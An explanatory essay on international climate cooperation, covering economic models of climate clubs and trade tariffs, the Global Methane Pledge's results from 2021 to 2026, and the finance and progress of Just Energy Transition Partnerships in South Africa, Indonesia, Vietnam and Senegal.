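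This matters more now than in 2015. Nordhaus's central estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was about $24, but later modellers have used $156, based on work by the US Environmental Protection Agency. If the higher estimate is more accurate, the club works well only at carbon prices far below the damage each tonne causes.

In six of the 44 versions, regions kept joining and leaving without ever reaching a stable membership. In the versions with a tariff, Canada joined most often (88%) and South Africa least (45%), with the United States at 70%, China at 63% and India at 53%. Countries that emit a lot per dollar of output have more to lose from a carbon price.

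They also want a lower carbon price. If each tonne of CO2 causes $25 of damage, the best price for South Africa is $9, compared with $14 for China, $28 for the United States and $38 for the EU. Nordhaus leaves open how the founders would agree on a price. Pomerleau (2020), in *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club*, expects this to be very hard, because the right price depends on how much weight a government gives to future generations.

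Nordhaus called his results an extended example, not a proposal for a treaty, and warned that tying climate policy to trade could endanger the open trading system. His model also treats each country as a single actor pursuing its national interest, so it leaves out domestic influences such as coal lobbying and elections.

### No retaliation, by assumption

Nordhaus's results depend heavily on outsiders not retaliating against the club's tariffs. He estimates that the United States would gain $23 billion a year from founding a club with no other members, if it put a 2% tariff on the rest of the world and no country retaliated. If that were realistic, large countries would have reason to raise tariffs regardless of climate policy.

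He proposes "climate amendments" to trade law that would allow club members to impose the tariff and forbid outsiders to retaliate. Under current rules, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must generally treat each other's goods equally. Pomerleau points out that amending this rule requires the agreement of every WTO member, including the countries that would face the tariff. The club, which was designed to get around free-riding in the UN talks, would therefore need a consensus at the WTO before it could start.

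A legal ban also wouldn't necessarily stop a government that felt wronged. China had already threatened a trade war over border adjustments by 2011. Pomerleau also cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the tariffs the United States and its trading partners had imposed since January 2018 would make the American economy about 0.3% smaller by 2020.

Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, found that when outsiders retaliate, tariffs weaken a small club and strengthen a large one. For example, among ten equal countries that all trade with one another, a country deciding whether to join a club of two faces tariffs from two countries if it stays out and retaliation from seven if it joins. If the club already has seven members, the country faces tariffs from seven if it stays out and retaliation from only two if it joins.

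In their model with retaliation, having no club is always a stable outcome. In most of their simulations, the smallest club that could survive with tariffs was much larger than the one that would form without them, so a club could not reach that size by adding one country at a time.

The published version adds that a larger coalition could still make the world worse off, because the lost trade may outweigh the benefit to the climate (Hagen and Schneider 2021). In their summary of the study, Hagen and Schneider call both Europe and the United States indispensable. *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions* (Hagen and Schneider 2022) argues that the threat of tariffs is better suited to keeping members in a global club than to building one.

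Adding retaliation changed the conclusions. Their result does not seem to come from a different model of trade, since an early comparison in Hagen and Schneider's *Trade Sanctions and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* found that Nordhaus's simplified equations for the effects of tariffs worked fairly well compared with a fuller trade model.

Other research on retaliation is mixed. Hagen and Schneider describe a 2016 study by Böhringer and colleagues in which trade measures could still encourage cooperation, though the study did not test whether members would stay. A 2017 study by Böhringer and Rutherford found that even a trade war would not force the United States back into the Paris Agreement, because its market is too important to other countries.

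### Border taxes compared with a club

In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) give the most detailed comparison of the two uses of trade policy. They modelled trade, energy use and emissions in 18 industries and 19 countries or regions, using 2014 data. They inferred how much each government cares about climate damage from the environmental taxes it already charged.

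They first let every government choose the domestic carbon tax that suited it best, which cut world emissions by 5.4%. When governments added the border taxes that suited them best, the cut rose to 6.6%. If every government had instead charged the carbon tax that was best for the world, emissions would have fallen by 41%. Border taxes therefore closed only 3.4% of the gap between the cut from self-interested domestic taxes and the cut that was best for the world.

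Farrokhi and Lashkaripour give three reasons for this. First, the taxes in their model depend on the average emissions of a whole industry in the exporting country, so a single firm gains nothing by becoming cleaner. Second, over 80% of emissions from production come from industries that trade little, with trade worth less than 15% of their output. Third, when border taxes reduce demand for fossil fuels, the fuels become cheaper, so countries with little or no carbon tax burn more of them. In the model, Saudi Arabia's emissions rise by 11.5% with the border taxes and by 4.8% without them.

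The first reason may not apply to the EU's actual border charge, which takes account of individual producers' emissions where possible. Governments in the model also use the simulated taxes to get better prices for their exports and imports, so the taxes are not pure carbon charges. But when Farrokhi and Lashkaripour simulated border taxes designed to benefit the whole world, emissions fell by only 0.9%.

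Farrokhi and Lashkaripour then modeled tariffs as a threat, as Nordhaus had proposed, but allowed outsiders to retaliate. In this version, a few founders commit to a carbon price, and other countries join in rounds, when membership costs them less than facing the tariffs. With the EU and the United States as founders, for example, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey join in the first round, China joins much later, and Australia and India join last. For each set of founders, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would eventually join.

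| Founders | Highest carbon price with every country in | Cut in world emissions | Share of the ideal 41% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

The 33–68% is a share of the whole 41% cut, including the part that governments would make anyway, so it is not directly comparable with the 3.4% for border taxes. The club would close about 22–64% of the gap used for the border-tax figure. This is still far more than border taxes achieve, because a club member has to tax all its emissions, including those from power stations and trucks that never export anything.

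A lot depends on the founders, but the model tests their participation less strictly than that of later members. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour assume that founders commit in advance, and check only that each ends up better off than it was in 2014. They do not check whether a founder would gain more by leaving others to found the club, which is the original free-riding problem. For countries that join later, they check that none would gain by leaving on its own.

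This may also explain why the EU can succeed alone in this model, while Hagen and Schneider consider the United States indispensable. Retaliation hurts a club most when it is small, and the founders here cannot give up at that stage. With the United States now outside the Paris Agreement, the row for the EU alone is the most relevant, and it also has the lowest carbon price.

### A club with two tiers

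Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, accepts that a club may never attract many full members and tries to make a small one more effective. A few large economies form the first tier and choose their own carbon price. All other countries must charge a fixed fraction of that price or face tariffs.

In his main result, the first tier is the United States and the EU, and the fraction is 43%. If these founders raise their carbon price by $10, everyone else's rises by $4.30, so the founders get more climate benefit for each dollar they spend, much as donors do when someone matches their gifts. The lower price for other countries also brings in cheap emission cuts that an ordinary small club would miss, and gives those countries less reason to start a trade war.

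Iverson compares four outcomes by how much of the efficient emission cut they achieve:

- If every country acts alone, the world achieves 7%.
- An ordinary club of the United States and the EU raises this to 9%.
- The two-tier club achieves 32%.
- If the United States and the EU cannot hold each other to a common policy, the two-tier club achieves only 16%.

These are revised figures, which Iverson published after correcting a calibration error.

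Retaliation is again the weak point. Iverson assumes a rule for how much pressure outsiders will tolerate before they start a trade war, and the first tier sets the fraction just low enough to avoid one. Nobody knows where that limit is, and if outsiders would tolerate less than Iverson assumes, the fraction would have to fall, and so would the founders' own carbon price.

Iverson also expects critics to call the arrangement "neocolonial bullying", since rich countries would be forcing poorer ones to act on a problem the rich mostly caused. He replies that somebody has to apply pressure, and that the second tier would gain the most, since it would get a large reduction in climate damage at a lower cost. That may be true, but the second tier would have no say in the price. The countries that objected at Copenhagen to a text written by a small group would probably object to this too.

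### Rich countries, poor countries and oil exporters

Nordhaus treated a dollar as equally valuable everywhere and took the carbon price and tariff as given. In *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, Bourany (2025) instead looks for the combination of members, carbon tax and tariff that would maximize world welfare. He counts a dollar as worth more to a poor country. His model also includes markets for oil, gas and coal, so it can show what happens to countries that depend on selling them.

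The best club he finds has a carbon tax of $110 a tonne and a 50% tariff on goods from outsiders. Every country joins except Russia and other former Soviet countries, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. If free-riding were not a problem, the best tax would be $130, with every country included. The club's tax is lower because several countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Africa would leave if it were higher.

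The tariff is ten times the 5% that was nearly enough in Nordhaus's model at a $50 carbon price, but some major oil and gas exporters still stay out. A tariff can take away at most what a country gains from trade, and these countries export relatively little besides fuel, which the club still buys tariff-free in the main version of the model. When Bourany adds tariffs on their oil and gas, they join, and the club can reach the $130 carbon tax.

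He also asks whether a border adjustment could replace the penalty tariff. Production emits only about 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide per dollar of goods, so at the club's carbon price of $110 a tonne, the charge would be around 3% of a product's value. To have the same effect as the 50% tariff, members would have to charge imports $1,250 a tonne, more than ten times what they charged their own firms. A border adjustment that treats foreign and domestic producers equally is therefore a weak way of getting countries to join, as Nordhaus had found with a much simpler model.

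Outsiders do not retaliate in the main version of Bourany's model. When he lets them retaliate together, a club with a high carbon tax and moderate tariffs becomes harder to sustain. A club that is already large enough can get everyone to join by threatening a full trade war, which is consistent with Hagen and Schneider's threshold.

Economists disagree on whether inequality calls for a lower carbon price. Bourany's price of $130 a tonne is below the damage that a tonne does, partly because he accounts for the tax's cost to poor countries when nobody compensates them. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) finds that the best uniform price is 15% higher when policy takes inequality into account than when it does not. The two results use different benchmarks, so they do not directly contradict each other. But poor countries suffer from both warming and carbon taxes, so the answer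 can depend on which a modeller thinks hurts them more.

### Who could start a club

Most of these models are designed to find an arrangement that would last once formed. *The Club Approach* (2017) instead examines how a club might grow from its first members. It uses an agent-based model, in which each simulated country makes its own decisions by simple rules, round by round.

The simulation has 141 actors, with the EU counted as one. Members must spend 1% of their GDP on cutting emissions, and in return they share a preferential trade agreement. "Enthusiastic" countries join at the start without expecting anything back, while "reluctant" ones join only if they would gain from it. Members can also promise to cut their emissions further if a particular country joins.

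Club growth in the model depended heavily on trade benefits. Members' conditional promises achieved almost nothing without them. When the benefits were worth about 0.3% of GDP to a club of the EU and the United States, similar to estimates for a real transatlantic trade deal, most clubs attracted only one or two large emitters. When the benefits were twice as large and members also made conditional promises, every club grew to cover around 80% of world emissions.

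A club's success also depended on who founded it. The EU or the United States could start a lasting club alone under some conditions. China could not in most of the simulations, though it was usually among the first to join a club others had started. The 30 countries most vulnerable to climate change had the strongest motive to form a club but little to offer in trade. Without conditional promises, they recruited only China, even when the trade benefits were largest.

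These results assume that some governments will spend 1% of GDP before any others have agreed to, and will stay in the club unless they would be better off with no club at all. The main simulations also assume that the benefits of cutting emissions are three times the costs. When the benefits were half as large, there was little cooperation unless the trade benefits were large.

Founders could also pay reluctant countries to join, an option Nordhaus ruled out. In another agent-based study, *Side payments*, one or two large emitters could start a club that grew to cover a substantial share of world emissions, again if the benefits were about three times the costs. The payments in the model came to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. By comparison, developed countries struggled to reach the $100 billion a year they had promised at Copenhagen.

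## The Global Methane Pledge, 2021 to 2026

The United States and the European Union announced the Global Methane Pledge at the Major Economies Forum in September 2021 and launched it that November at COP26 in Glasgow. The pledge has no penalties, unlike the clubs economists were modelling at the time, and about four-fifths of the world's countries have since joined.

### A target without national shares

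Participants agree to take voluntary action towards a collective goal of cutting the world's human-caused methane emissions by at least 30% from 2020 levels by 2030. The founding statement, the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Global Methane Pledge* (2021), calls this "a global, not a national reduction target".

Each government also makes promises of its own, none of which includes a number. UNEP's *Global Methane Status Report 2025* (2025) lists these as taking "comprehensive domestic action", improving the government's emission statistics, publishing up-to-date information on its policies and supporting existing international work on methane.

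A small example shows what follows from a purely collective target. Suppose countries A, B and C each emit 100 tonnes a year and promise to cut their total from 300 tonnes to 210. By the deadline, A has cut its emissions to 70 tonnes, B still emits 100 and C has grown to 110. The total is 280, so the group has missed its target by 70 tonnes. But each country can propose a way of dividing the 210 tonnes under which it did its part:

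| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual emissions | 70 | 100 | 110 | 280 |
| A's proposal: everyone cuts by 30% | 70 | 70 | 70 | 210 |
| B's proposal: countries with cheap cuts do more | 40 | 100 | 70 | 210 |
| C's proposal: poorer countries may grow | 30 | 70 | 110 | 210 |

Under C's proposal, even A, the only country that cut anything, has fallen 40 tonnes short. The three never agreed on how to divide the cuts, so none of them has broken the promise. The $100 billion that rich countries promised at Copenhagen had the same weakness.

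The 30% target is also harder for members to meet than it looks, because it covers global methane emissions and members produce only about 60% of them. The world emitted about 352 million tonnes in 2020, so meeting the target requires a cut of roughly 105 million tonnes. If non-members' emissions stayed level, members would have to cut their own by about half.

### Members and absentees

The pledge's membership grew quickly at first and then levelled off. More than 100 countries joined at the launch. The IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2022* (2022) counted 111 members, with 45% of emissions, and the IEA's *Global Methane Pledge* put membership at about 150 by December 2022. Since 2025 the pledge has had 159 countries plus the European Commission as members. UNEP put their share of emissions at 57%, while Hoppe and Scheewel's evaluation for the NewClimate Institute, *Global Methane Pledge* (2026),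 put it at 61%.

China, India and Russia have not joined the pledge, and together they produce 30% of the world's methane by UNEP's figures. Iran, South Africa, Algeria and Thailand are also outside it, as is Turkey, which hosted the latest COP. Countries can still act on methane without joining. China, for example, adopted a national methane plan in 2023 and co-hosted a summit on methane and similar gases at the COP in Turkey.

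The United States is still a member, but Canada has replaced it as co-convener with the EU. American oil and gas companies now have until January 2027 to comply with several methane rules, and Congress has postponed a charge on their methane emissions until 2034. The pledge has survived a change of US president better than the Major Economies Forum did because other governments were ready to run it, but it could not prevent the United States, one of its founders, from weakening domestic methane rules.

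### Where emissions are heading

UNEP and the Climate and Clean Air Coalition published projections for 2030 in November 2025. IIASA's *Getting back on track to reduce methane emissions* (2026) describes a newer study by IIASA and UNEP.

| Scenario | Methane emissions in 2030 compared with 2020 |
|---|---|
| Forecast made in 2021 | 9% higher |
| Laws in force in 2025 | 5% higher |
| Governments fully carry out their submitted plans | 8% lower (2025 report) or 11% lower (2026 study) |
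| The pledge's goal | 30% lower |
| Every country fully uses every known technical measure | 32% lower |

The goal is therefore only just technically achievable, and only if countries outside the pledge also do everything they can. *France Seeks Near-Zero Methane Target For Oil And Gas In COP31 Deal* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the world is on track for little more than a third of the promised cut. That matches the 11% figure, which assumes that governments carry out all their plans.

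Cost explains only part of the shortfall. The full set of measures would cost $127 billion a year, but UNEP estimates that the cheaper ones, which make up over 80% of the possible emissions cut, would save $8 billion a year overall. Those measures alone would bring emissions about 26% below the 2020 level. Much of the remaining cost, about $80 billion a year, is for stopping leaks at refineries and in pipelines and city gas networks.

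The International Energy Agency is more pessimistic about national plans. It calculates in *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026) that pledge members' climate plans under the Paris Agreement imply a 15% increase in their methane emissions between 2020 and 2030. UNEP's projection also counts separate methane plans and includes countries outside the pledge. The two estimates also differ because many governments set their targets relative to forecast emissions. If a government expects its emissions to grow from 100 tonnes to 140 and promises to stay 20% below that forecast, it can emit 112 tonnes and keep its promise.

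### Many plans, few cuts

By June 2025, 127 countries had methane measures in their climate plans, up from 92 before 2020. Most of them had measures for waste. Only 35 had measures for fossil fuel production, where most of the cheap cuts are, though many countries produce no fossil fuels. Nearly 100 countries have also written or are writing separate national methane plans.

Far fewer members have committed to a numerical target. UNEP found only six whose targets are comparable to the pledge's: Canada, Japan, Moldova, Norway, the United States and Vietnam. The IEA concludes that most members have yet to take concrete action.

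Evidence of actual reductions is scarcer still. Hoppe and Scheewel compared emissions between 2020 and 2024 in ten large emitters that had joined the pledge and ten that had not. Emissions fell in one member and three non-members, never by more than 0.3% a year. Reaching the goal at a steady pace would require cuts of 3% a year. They found no evidence that members were doing better than non-members.

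When Australia joined the Global Methane Pledge in 2022, its government stressed that the commitment was "aspirational" and "non-binding", and ruled out laws or taxes to reduce methane from livestock. The government expects Australia's methane emissions to be only 1.5% lower in 2030 than in 2020. Joining did not lead it to set a methane target or write a comprehensive strategy.

Nigeria is the more encouraging case. It introduced methane regulations after joining the pledge, and Hoppe and Scheewel think the pledge strengthened Nigeria's ambition and sped up its policies. But Nigeria already had several policies and had belonged to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition since 2012, so it was probably one of the members most likely to act without the pledge. Its emission data are too poor to show whether the regulations have worked.

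### Inventories and satellites

Most national methane figures are calculated, not measured. In the simplest method, a government multiplies the amount of an activity by a standard emission factor. If a country has a million cattle and assumes 60 kilograms of methane per animal per year, it reports 60,000 tonnes a year. If farmers then change the feed and each animal emits 10% less, the reported figure stays the same. More detailed methods can show such a change because they use national data on factors such as feed and animal size.

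Developing countries have improved their methods for estimating methane emissions since the pledge began. Among those that submitted reports in 2024, 27 used a more detailed method to estimate the methane that cattle and other livestock belch, compared with 16 before the pledge. For solid waste, the number rose from 15 to 26. Better estimation is one of the few promises in the pledge on which progress is easy to see, although other causes, such as the Paris Agreement's reporting rules, may also have contributed.

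Oil and gas companies' figures are often unreliable too. Studies that measure methane near wells and mines keep finding more than companies and governments report. In October 2026, the UN said that methane was still not being measured properly for more than half of the world's oil and gas production, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Méi schiedlech wéi Kuelendioxid* (2026).

Satellites provide an independent check. Methane absorbs sunlight at particular infrared wavelengths. A satellite measures the sunlight reflected from the ground, and if those wavelengths are unusually weak over one spot, the air there contains extra methane. Analysts use the wind speed to estimate how fast the source is emitting. For example, if a plume contains two tonnes of extra methane and the wind carries the gas away in half an hour, the source is emitting about four tonnes an hour.

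Satellite detection works best for large leaks on open land. Clouds, snow, mountains and the sea make it harder. In 2025, satellites detected more than 5 million tonnes of methane from very large leaks in the oil and gas industry, about 6% of the IEA's estimate of the industry's total methane emissions. Satellites are therefore good at finding the worst sites, but can't yet verify a whole country's emissions.

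### Alerts that few governments answer

In 2023, UNEP introduced the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which turns these observations into warnings:

1. Software and analysts search data from more than 35 satellite instruments for large plumes and trace them to their source.
2. UNEP notifies the country's designated contact, usually in a ministry, a regulator or the national oil company. By early 2026, 24 countries had named one. For the others, the notification goes to the country's representative to UNEP.
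3. The government is supposed to find out what happened, get the operator to fix the leak and report back.

By June 2026, UNEP had sent more than 5,000 alerts, according to Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026). Governments or companies answered about 12% of those issued in 2025. In July 2026, Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) put the rate at 13%. These rates overstate repairs, because UNEP counts an alert as answered when the contact sends information about the leak, even if nobody has fixed it.

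Countries that had named a contact responded to nearly a third of the methane sources UNEP told them about, while those without one responded to 2%. Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Yemen responded to almost all of theirs. Naming a contact probably explains some of the difference, but governments that intend to respond are also more likely to name one.

UNEP wants countries to respond to 80% of major leaks by 2030, a rate only ten countries have reached. Some governments are trying to make responses mandatory. Kazakhstan, for instance, is drafting rules that would require operators to respond to leaks that satellites detect. In the United States, by contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency said in October 2026 that it would propose ending the Super Emitter Program, a Biden-era policy on large methane leaks, according to Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More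 Than Ever*.

### The EU's import rules

The EU has gone furthest in turning the pledge into law. Its methane regulation requires energy companies in the EU to measure their emissions and to find and repair leaks, and it bans venting methane from coal mine drainage systems. The regulation also applies to imports, and it is the only measure linked to the pledge that foreign producers can face at a border.

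The import rules become stricter over time. Since May 2025, importers of oil, gas and coal have had to report where the fuel came from, how it travelled and what the producer does to monitor and control methane. Until 2030, the EU is asking foreign producers mainly for information. From then on, imported fuel will have to meet a limit on methane intensity, the amount of methane emitted per unit of fuel.

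Even the reporting has been difficult, because gas from many wells mixes in pipelines and tankers, and a buyer may not know which wells it came from. EU energy ministers have therefore endorsed two ways for importers to show compliance: certification and "trace-and-claim", which follows a quantity of fuel through sales records. These should make it easier to comply, but may also make the reported methane figure less likely to match the fuel that arrives. The EU has another reason to be lenient while the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz is disrupting about a fifth of the world's trade in liquefied gas.

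The EU's import rules do not turn the pledge into a club, because they set the same requirements for fuel from Nigeria, which has joined, and Algeria, which has not. This is probably an advantage, since the rules reward exporters for cleaner production rather than for their government's membership.

Their reach is limited. According to the IEA, the oil and gas that the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and China imported in 2024 accounted for 15 million tonnes of methane, compared with about 124 million tonnes from all fossil fuels, and the EU buys only part of that imported fuel. Producers could also send their cleanest fuel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. The limit would affect more of the market if other large importers adopted it, and Britain, Japan and South Korea have begun looking at the methane linked to their imports.

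### Attempts to make the pledge firmer

At COP31 in November 2026, France proposed that the conference's main decision call on oil and gas companies to reach near-zero methane emissions by 2030 and end routine flaring and venting. A draft partly matched this proposal. According to *The Methane Emergency Is Not a False Alarm* by UCLA's STOP Methane Project and Escudero (2026), it called for faster cuts, leak repair and an end to routine flaring.

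The conference's main text, which contained the methane passage, collapsed over other disputes. At least 32 countries rejected the text, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). They included the EU, and therefore France.

The pledge's own members were not much keener. A ministerial declaration that week urged governments to turn their commitments into "policies, regulations and investment plans". Anderson reports that only seven of the 160 participants endorsed it at first: Belgium, Britain, Canada, Germany, Indonesia, Micronesia and Norway. Others may sign later, but asking members for more seems to be difficult under the pledge, as it is in the Climate and Clean Air Coalition.

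### More attention, but no fall in emissions

Supporters of the pledge can point to real changes. Governments have written far more methane measures into their climate plans, and high-level methane commitments now cover about 80% of the world's fossil fuel production, up from 50% in 2021. Foundations had given more than $530 million to cut methane since the launch, and at COP31 they promised another $480 million for methane and similar pollutants, according to Xinhua's *COP31 summit mobilizes over 480 mln USD to curb methane, super pollutants* (2026). These sums are large for campaigns, research and advice, but small compared with the $127 billion a year that the full set of measures would cost.

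The forecast for methane emissions in 2030 is also 14 million tonnes lower than it was in 2021. UNEP attributes this to new waste rules in Europe and North America and to slow growth in gas markets. The pledge may have helped bring about the waste rules, but it did not contribute to the slow growth in gas markets.

Comparisons with cars can make methane cuts sound larger than they are. Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) compares the effect of recent action by governments and energy companies to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. If a typical car emits 4.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, that is about 120 million tonnes, or roughly 1% of the warming effect of a year's methane emissions from human activity.

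Methane emissions have continued to rise since 2020 despite the pledge. The IEA sees no sign that methane emissions from fossil fuels are falling. Companies now leak about 10% less methane per unit of oil and gas at the production stage than in 2019, but they also produce more. Kim O'Dowd, a campaigner at the Environmental Investigation Agency, said the pledge "set the direction of travel but not the tools to get us there", according to the agency's *A step closer to worldwide action on methane and other climate-harming gases*.

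The pledge may have had some effect even though members and non-members have similar records. If it helped persuade China to write a methane plan, for example, comparing members with China would hide some of its influence. Emissions data are also poor, and some measures work slowly, since waste already in a landfill keeps producing methane for decades. These problems could hide only a modest effect, because a coalition on course for a 30% cut would be visible even in bad data by now. Most plausibly, the pledge helped governments that already wanted to act on methane and gave the others a way to show support without changing much.

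## Just Energy Transition Partnerships, 2021 to 2026

Just Energy Transition Partnerships offer developing countries money for joining, whereas the methane pledge offered governments very little. In each partnership, a group of rich governments promises a finance package to a single country, which in return accepts targets for cleaner electricity and writes a plan for investing the money. South Africa agreed to the first partnership at the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021. Indonesia and Vietnam followed in late 2022, and Senegal in June 2023.

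The word "just" refers to protecting the workers and towns that depend on coal. *The Just Energy Transition Partnership Crossroads* (Csanadi and Helmeci, 2025) traces the scheme to Meridian Economics, a South African think tank. In 2018, Meridian calculated that South Africa could avoid a billion tonnes of carbon emissions for less per tonne than the market price of carbon. Rich countries could therefore pay for cheap emission cuts, and South Africa could use the money to replace its coal plants. These were about 40 years old on average, compared with closer to ten in Indonesia, so closing them early would waste relatively little.

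Economists call this a side payment, which makes cooperation worthwhile for a country that would otherwise refuse. Nordhaus had ruled out such payments. The partnerships are also much looser than his club. The Council of the European Union's note *Just Energy Transition Partnership in support of the Just Transition* (2021) calls the South African declaration a "non-binding instrument", and no country faces a tariff for staying out.

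### What the donors promised

| Country | Headline sum | Terms of the donors' public money | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | $8.5 billion | 4% grants, 63% concessional loans, 18% commercial loans, 15% guarantees | National emissions of 420 million tonnes or less in 2030 |
| Indonesia | $20 billion, half of it private | About 3% grants, 60% concessional loans, 20% guarantees | 34% renewable energy by 2030 and net-zero emissions from electricity by 2050 |
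| Vietnam | $15.5 billion, half of it private | About 4% grants, 33% concessional loans | 47% of electricity from renewables by 2030 |
| Senegal | $2.7 billion | No detailed plan by October 2025 | 40% renewables in its generating capacity by 2030 |

A concessional loan has easier terms than the market offers. A guarantee is a donor's promise to repay a lender if the borrower cannot. The South African shares are calculated from the amounts in Engineering News' *$8.5bn ‘catalytic’ but insufficient to deliver $99bn Just Energy Transition Investment Plan*, and the other shares come from Csanadi and Helmeci. Indonesia has since raised its renewable target to 44% of electricity generation, according to RMIT's *Indonesia’s Energy Transition*.

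The Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, a group of banks and investors, was supposed to provide the private half of the Indonesian and Vietnamese packages. *Just Energy Transition Partnerships* (Karg, Gupta and Chen, 2025) puts the public money across all four countries at $30.8 billion, of which only 3–4% is grants.

Even the full sums would cover only part of the plans. South Africa estimated that it needed about $98 billion by 2027 and Indonesia about $97 billion by 2030. The donors expected their money to lower the risk for private investors, who would then provide much more.

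### What a concessional loan is worth

A headline total counts a dollar of loans the same as a dollar of grants, although the borrower must repay the loans. A fairer comparison uses the grant equivalent, the size of the grant that would leave the borrower as well off as the loan does.

For example, in November 2023 the German development bank KfW lent South Africa €500 million for 12 years at a fixed 4.4%, with a three-year grace period, according to Polity's *New $1.8bn-plus concessional loan package signed to support JET-IP* (2023). Suppose South Africa would otherwise have paid 7% to borrow in euros and repays the loan in nine equal instalments at the end of years 4 to 12.

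1. During each of the first four years it owes the full €500 million. It saves 2.6% of that in interest, or €13 million a year.
2. As it repays the loan, the saving shrinks, to €1.4 million in the last year. The savings over all 12 years add up to €104 million.
3. A euro saved in ten years is worth less than a euro today. Discounting each year's saving at 7% gives a value today of about €76 million.

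In symbols, if r is the market rate, i the loan's rate and Bₜ the debt outstanding during year t, then:

grant equivalent = sum over all years of (r − i) × Bₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

So the €500 million loan is worth about as much as a gift of €76 million, or 15% of its face value. The result depends heavily on the assumed market rate. At 6% the loan is worth €49 million, and at 8% about €101 million. (South Africa's ten-year bonds paid about 10% at the time, but that was presumably the rate for borrowing in rand, which carries a risk that the currency will lose value.)

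If the subsidy in all the concessional loans in the original South African package were worth 15% of their face value, it would come to about $800 million. Adding the $330 million in grants would bring the donors' gift to roughly $1.1 billion of the $8.5 billion, plus whatever the guarantees are worth. That total is a better measure than the full $8.5 billion of how much the donors were paying South Africa to cooperate.

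### How much money has moved

Governments and donors differ in whether they count money as approved, allocated, disbursed or "utilized", so the following figures are a better guide to the general pace than to exact spending.

| Period | South Africa | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | About $2 billion spent | About $1.1–1.2 billion disbursed |
| Late 2025 to January 2026 | About $3.8 billion allocated | $3.1 billion approved |
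| May to August 2026 | About $5.8 billion allocated | $3.93 billion "utilized" |

The first two South African figures come from the donors, in the UK government's *IPG Spending Progress Update* (2024) and the UK government's *IPG Spending Progress Update* (2025). The latest comes from Molelekwa, in *Unprepared projects hold back climate finance*, and amounts to 41% of nearly $14 billion in pledges. (Other governments and development banks have added to the original $8.5 billion.)

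Indonesia's latest figure is only 18% of the $21.4 billion now on offer, according to Investortrust's *Why Bottlenecks and Fiscal Realism Are Slowing a Landmark $21.4 Billion Clean* (2026). A further $4.8–5.5 billion in loans and equity was in process in January 2026, according to Energy Hub's *Delivery of JETP Funding Commitments* (2026). Daley and Lawrie write in *Why the world’s most ambitious coal phase-out deal has failed* that private money has not arrived on the expected scale in any of the four countries.

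In South Africa, donors allocated their pledges at very different rates. Germany had allocated all of its $2.68 billion and the World Bank all of its $1 billion, together nearly two-thirds of the total allocated. Britain had allocated 19% of its pledge. Spain had allocated $3 million of its $2.28 billion pledge, most of which was export credit. A $2.6 billion programme specifically for moving away from coal had allocated $50 million.

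The World Bank could move quickly because it lent the money to the government in support of electricity reforms, so it did not have to wait for a solar farm or power line to be ready. Germany also made several such loans. The money goes into the general budget, according to the National Treasury's *Treasury on bilateral loan agreements with World Bank, KfW and AfDB*. These loans may well reward useful reforms, but a large allocation is not evidence that South Africa has built or closed anything.

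### The American exit

On 28 February 2025 the United States told South Africa that it was leaving the partnership. By 5 March it had also withdrawn from Indonesia's and Vietnam's partnerships. It had never been part of Senegal's.

South Africa lost what remained of $56 million in grants, along with a potential $1 billion in commercial investment, according to the UK government's *12-month Just Energy Transition Partnership leaders’ update 2025*. The Outlier, a South African news site, reported that total pledges fell from $13.89 billion to $12.83 billion. By December they had risen to $13.7 billion, partly because Germany and the development banks had promised more.

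Germany also replaced the United States as co-leader of the Indonesian partnership, alongside Japan. The other partners raised their pledges to make up for the American share, according to IEEFA's *Building credibility in Indonesia's energy transition*. The partnerships survived the loss of a major member partly because the United States had promised only about 10% of the donors' money, mostly as guarantees and loans on ordinary terms.

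The indirect damage may be greater. Several leading financial institutions left the private alliance's banking group under threat from the US Justice Department, and Csanadi and Helmeci doubt that the private half of the Indonesian and Vietnamese packages will arrive. The United States also delayed South Africa's coal programme by objecting to its revised plan, which the fund's committee approved only in June 2025.

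### The plan to close Cirebon-1

Cirebon-1 is a 660-megawatt coal plant in West Java that opened in 2012. Its owners have a contract to sell electricity to PLN, Indonesia's state power company, until 2042. Closing it early was supposed to show that donors and private owners could agree on a price for retiring a plant that still had years to run.

The Asian Development Bank (ADB) began planning the plant's early closure with Indonesia in 2021, under a separate programme that later became part of the partnership. In December 2023 the bank, the government and the plant's owners provisionally agreed to close it almost seven years early (Reuters, 2023, *Indonesia, ADB, owners agree to shutter first coal-fired power station early*). They missed their end-of-2024 deadline for completing the deal, and the ADB attributed the delay to the difficulty of doing something new (Karyza, 2024, *ADB moves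 back funding timeline for first coal plant shutdown*).

On 5 December 2025 the economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, cancelled the plan. He said that Cirebon-1 was fairly young and cleaner than older plants, and that the government would look for an older one to close instead.

Mongabay's *Indonesia backs away from coal exit test case amid financial and* (2026) reports that critics thought the real reasons were financial. The finance ministry had estimated that replacing the plant with renewables could cost $1.3 billion, largely in subsidies. A PLN director said the company would owe about $3.8 billion in penalties over five years. Both were parties to the argument, so their figures may be high. But if PLN's figure is roughly right, closing this one plant would have cost more than all the money donors had approved for Indonesia by then.

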